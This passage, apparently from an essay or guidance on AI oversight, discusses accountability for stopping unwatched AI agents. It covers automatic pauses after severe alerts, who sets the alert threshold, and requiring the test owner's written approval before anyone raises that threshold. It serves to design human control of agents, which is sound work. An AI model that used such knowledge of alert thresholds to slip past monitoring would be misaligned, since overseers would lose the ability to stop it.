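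Someone also has to be responsible for the decision to stop an agent that nobody is watching closely. A lab can have its systems pause an agent automatically after a severe alert, so that people don't lose time waiting for one another. But a person still has to set the alert level that triggers the pause, and someone else may be tempted to raise it after too many false alarms. The owner of the test should have to approve any such change in writing, because if an alert then fails to sound, the change may be the only human decision left to examine.
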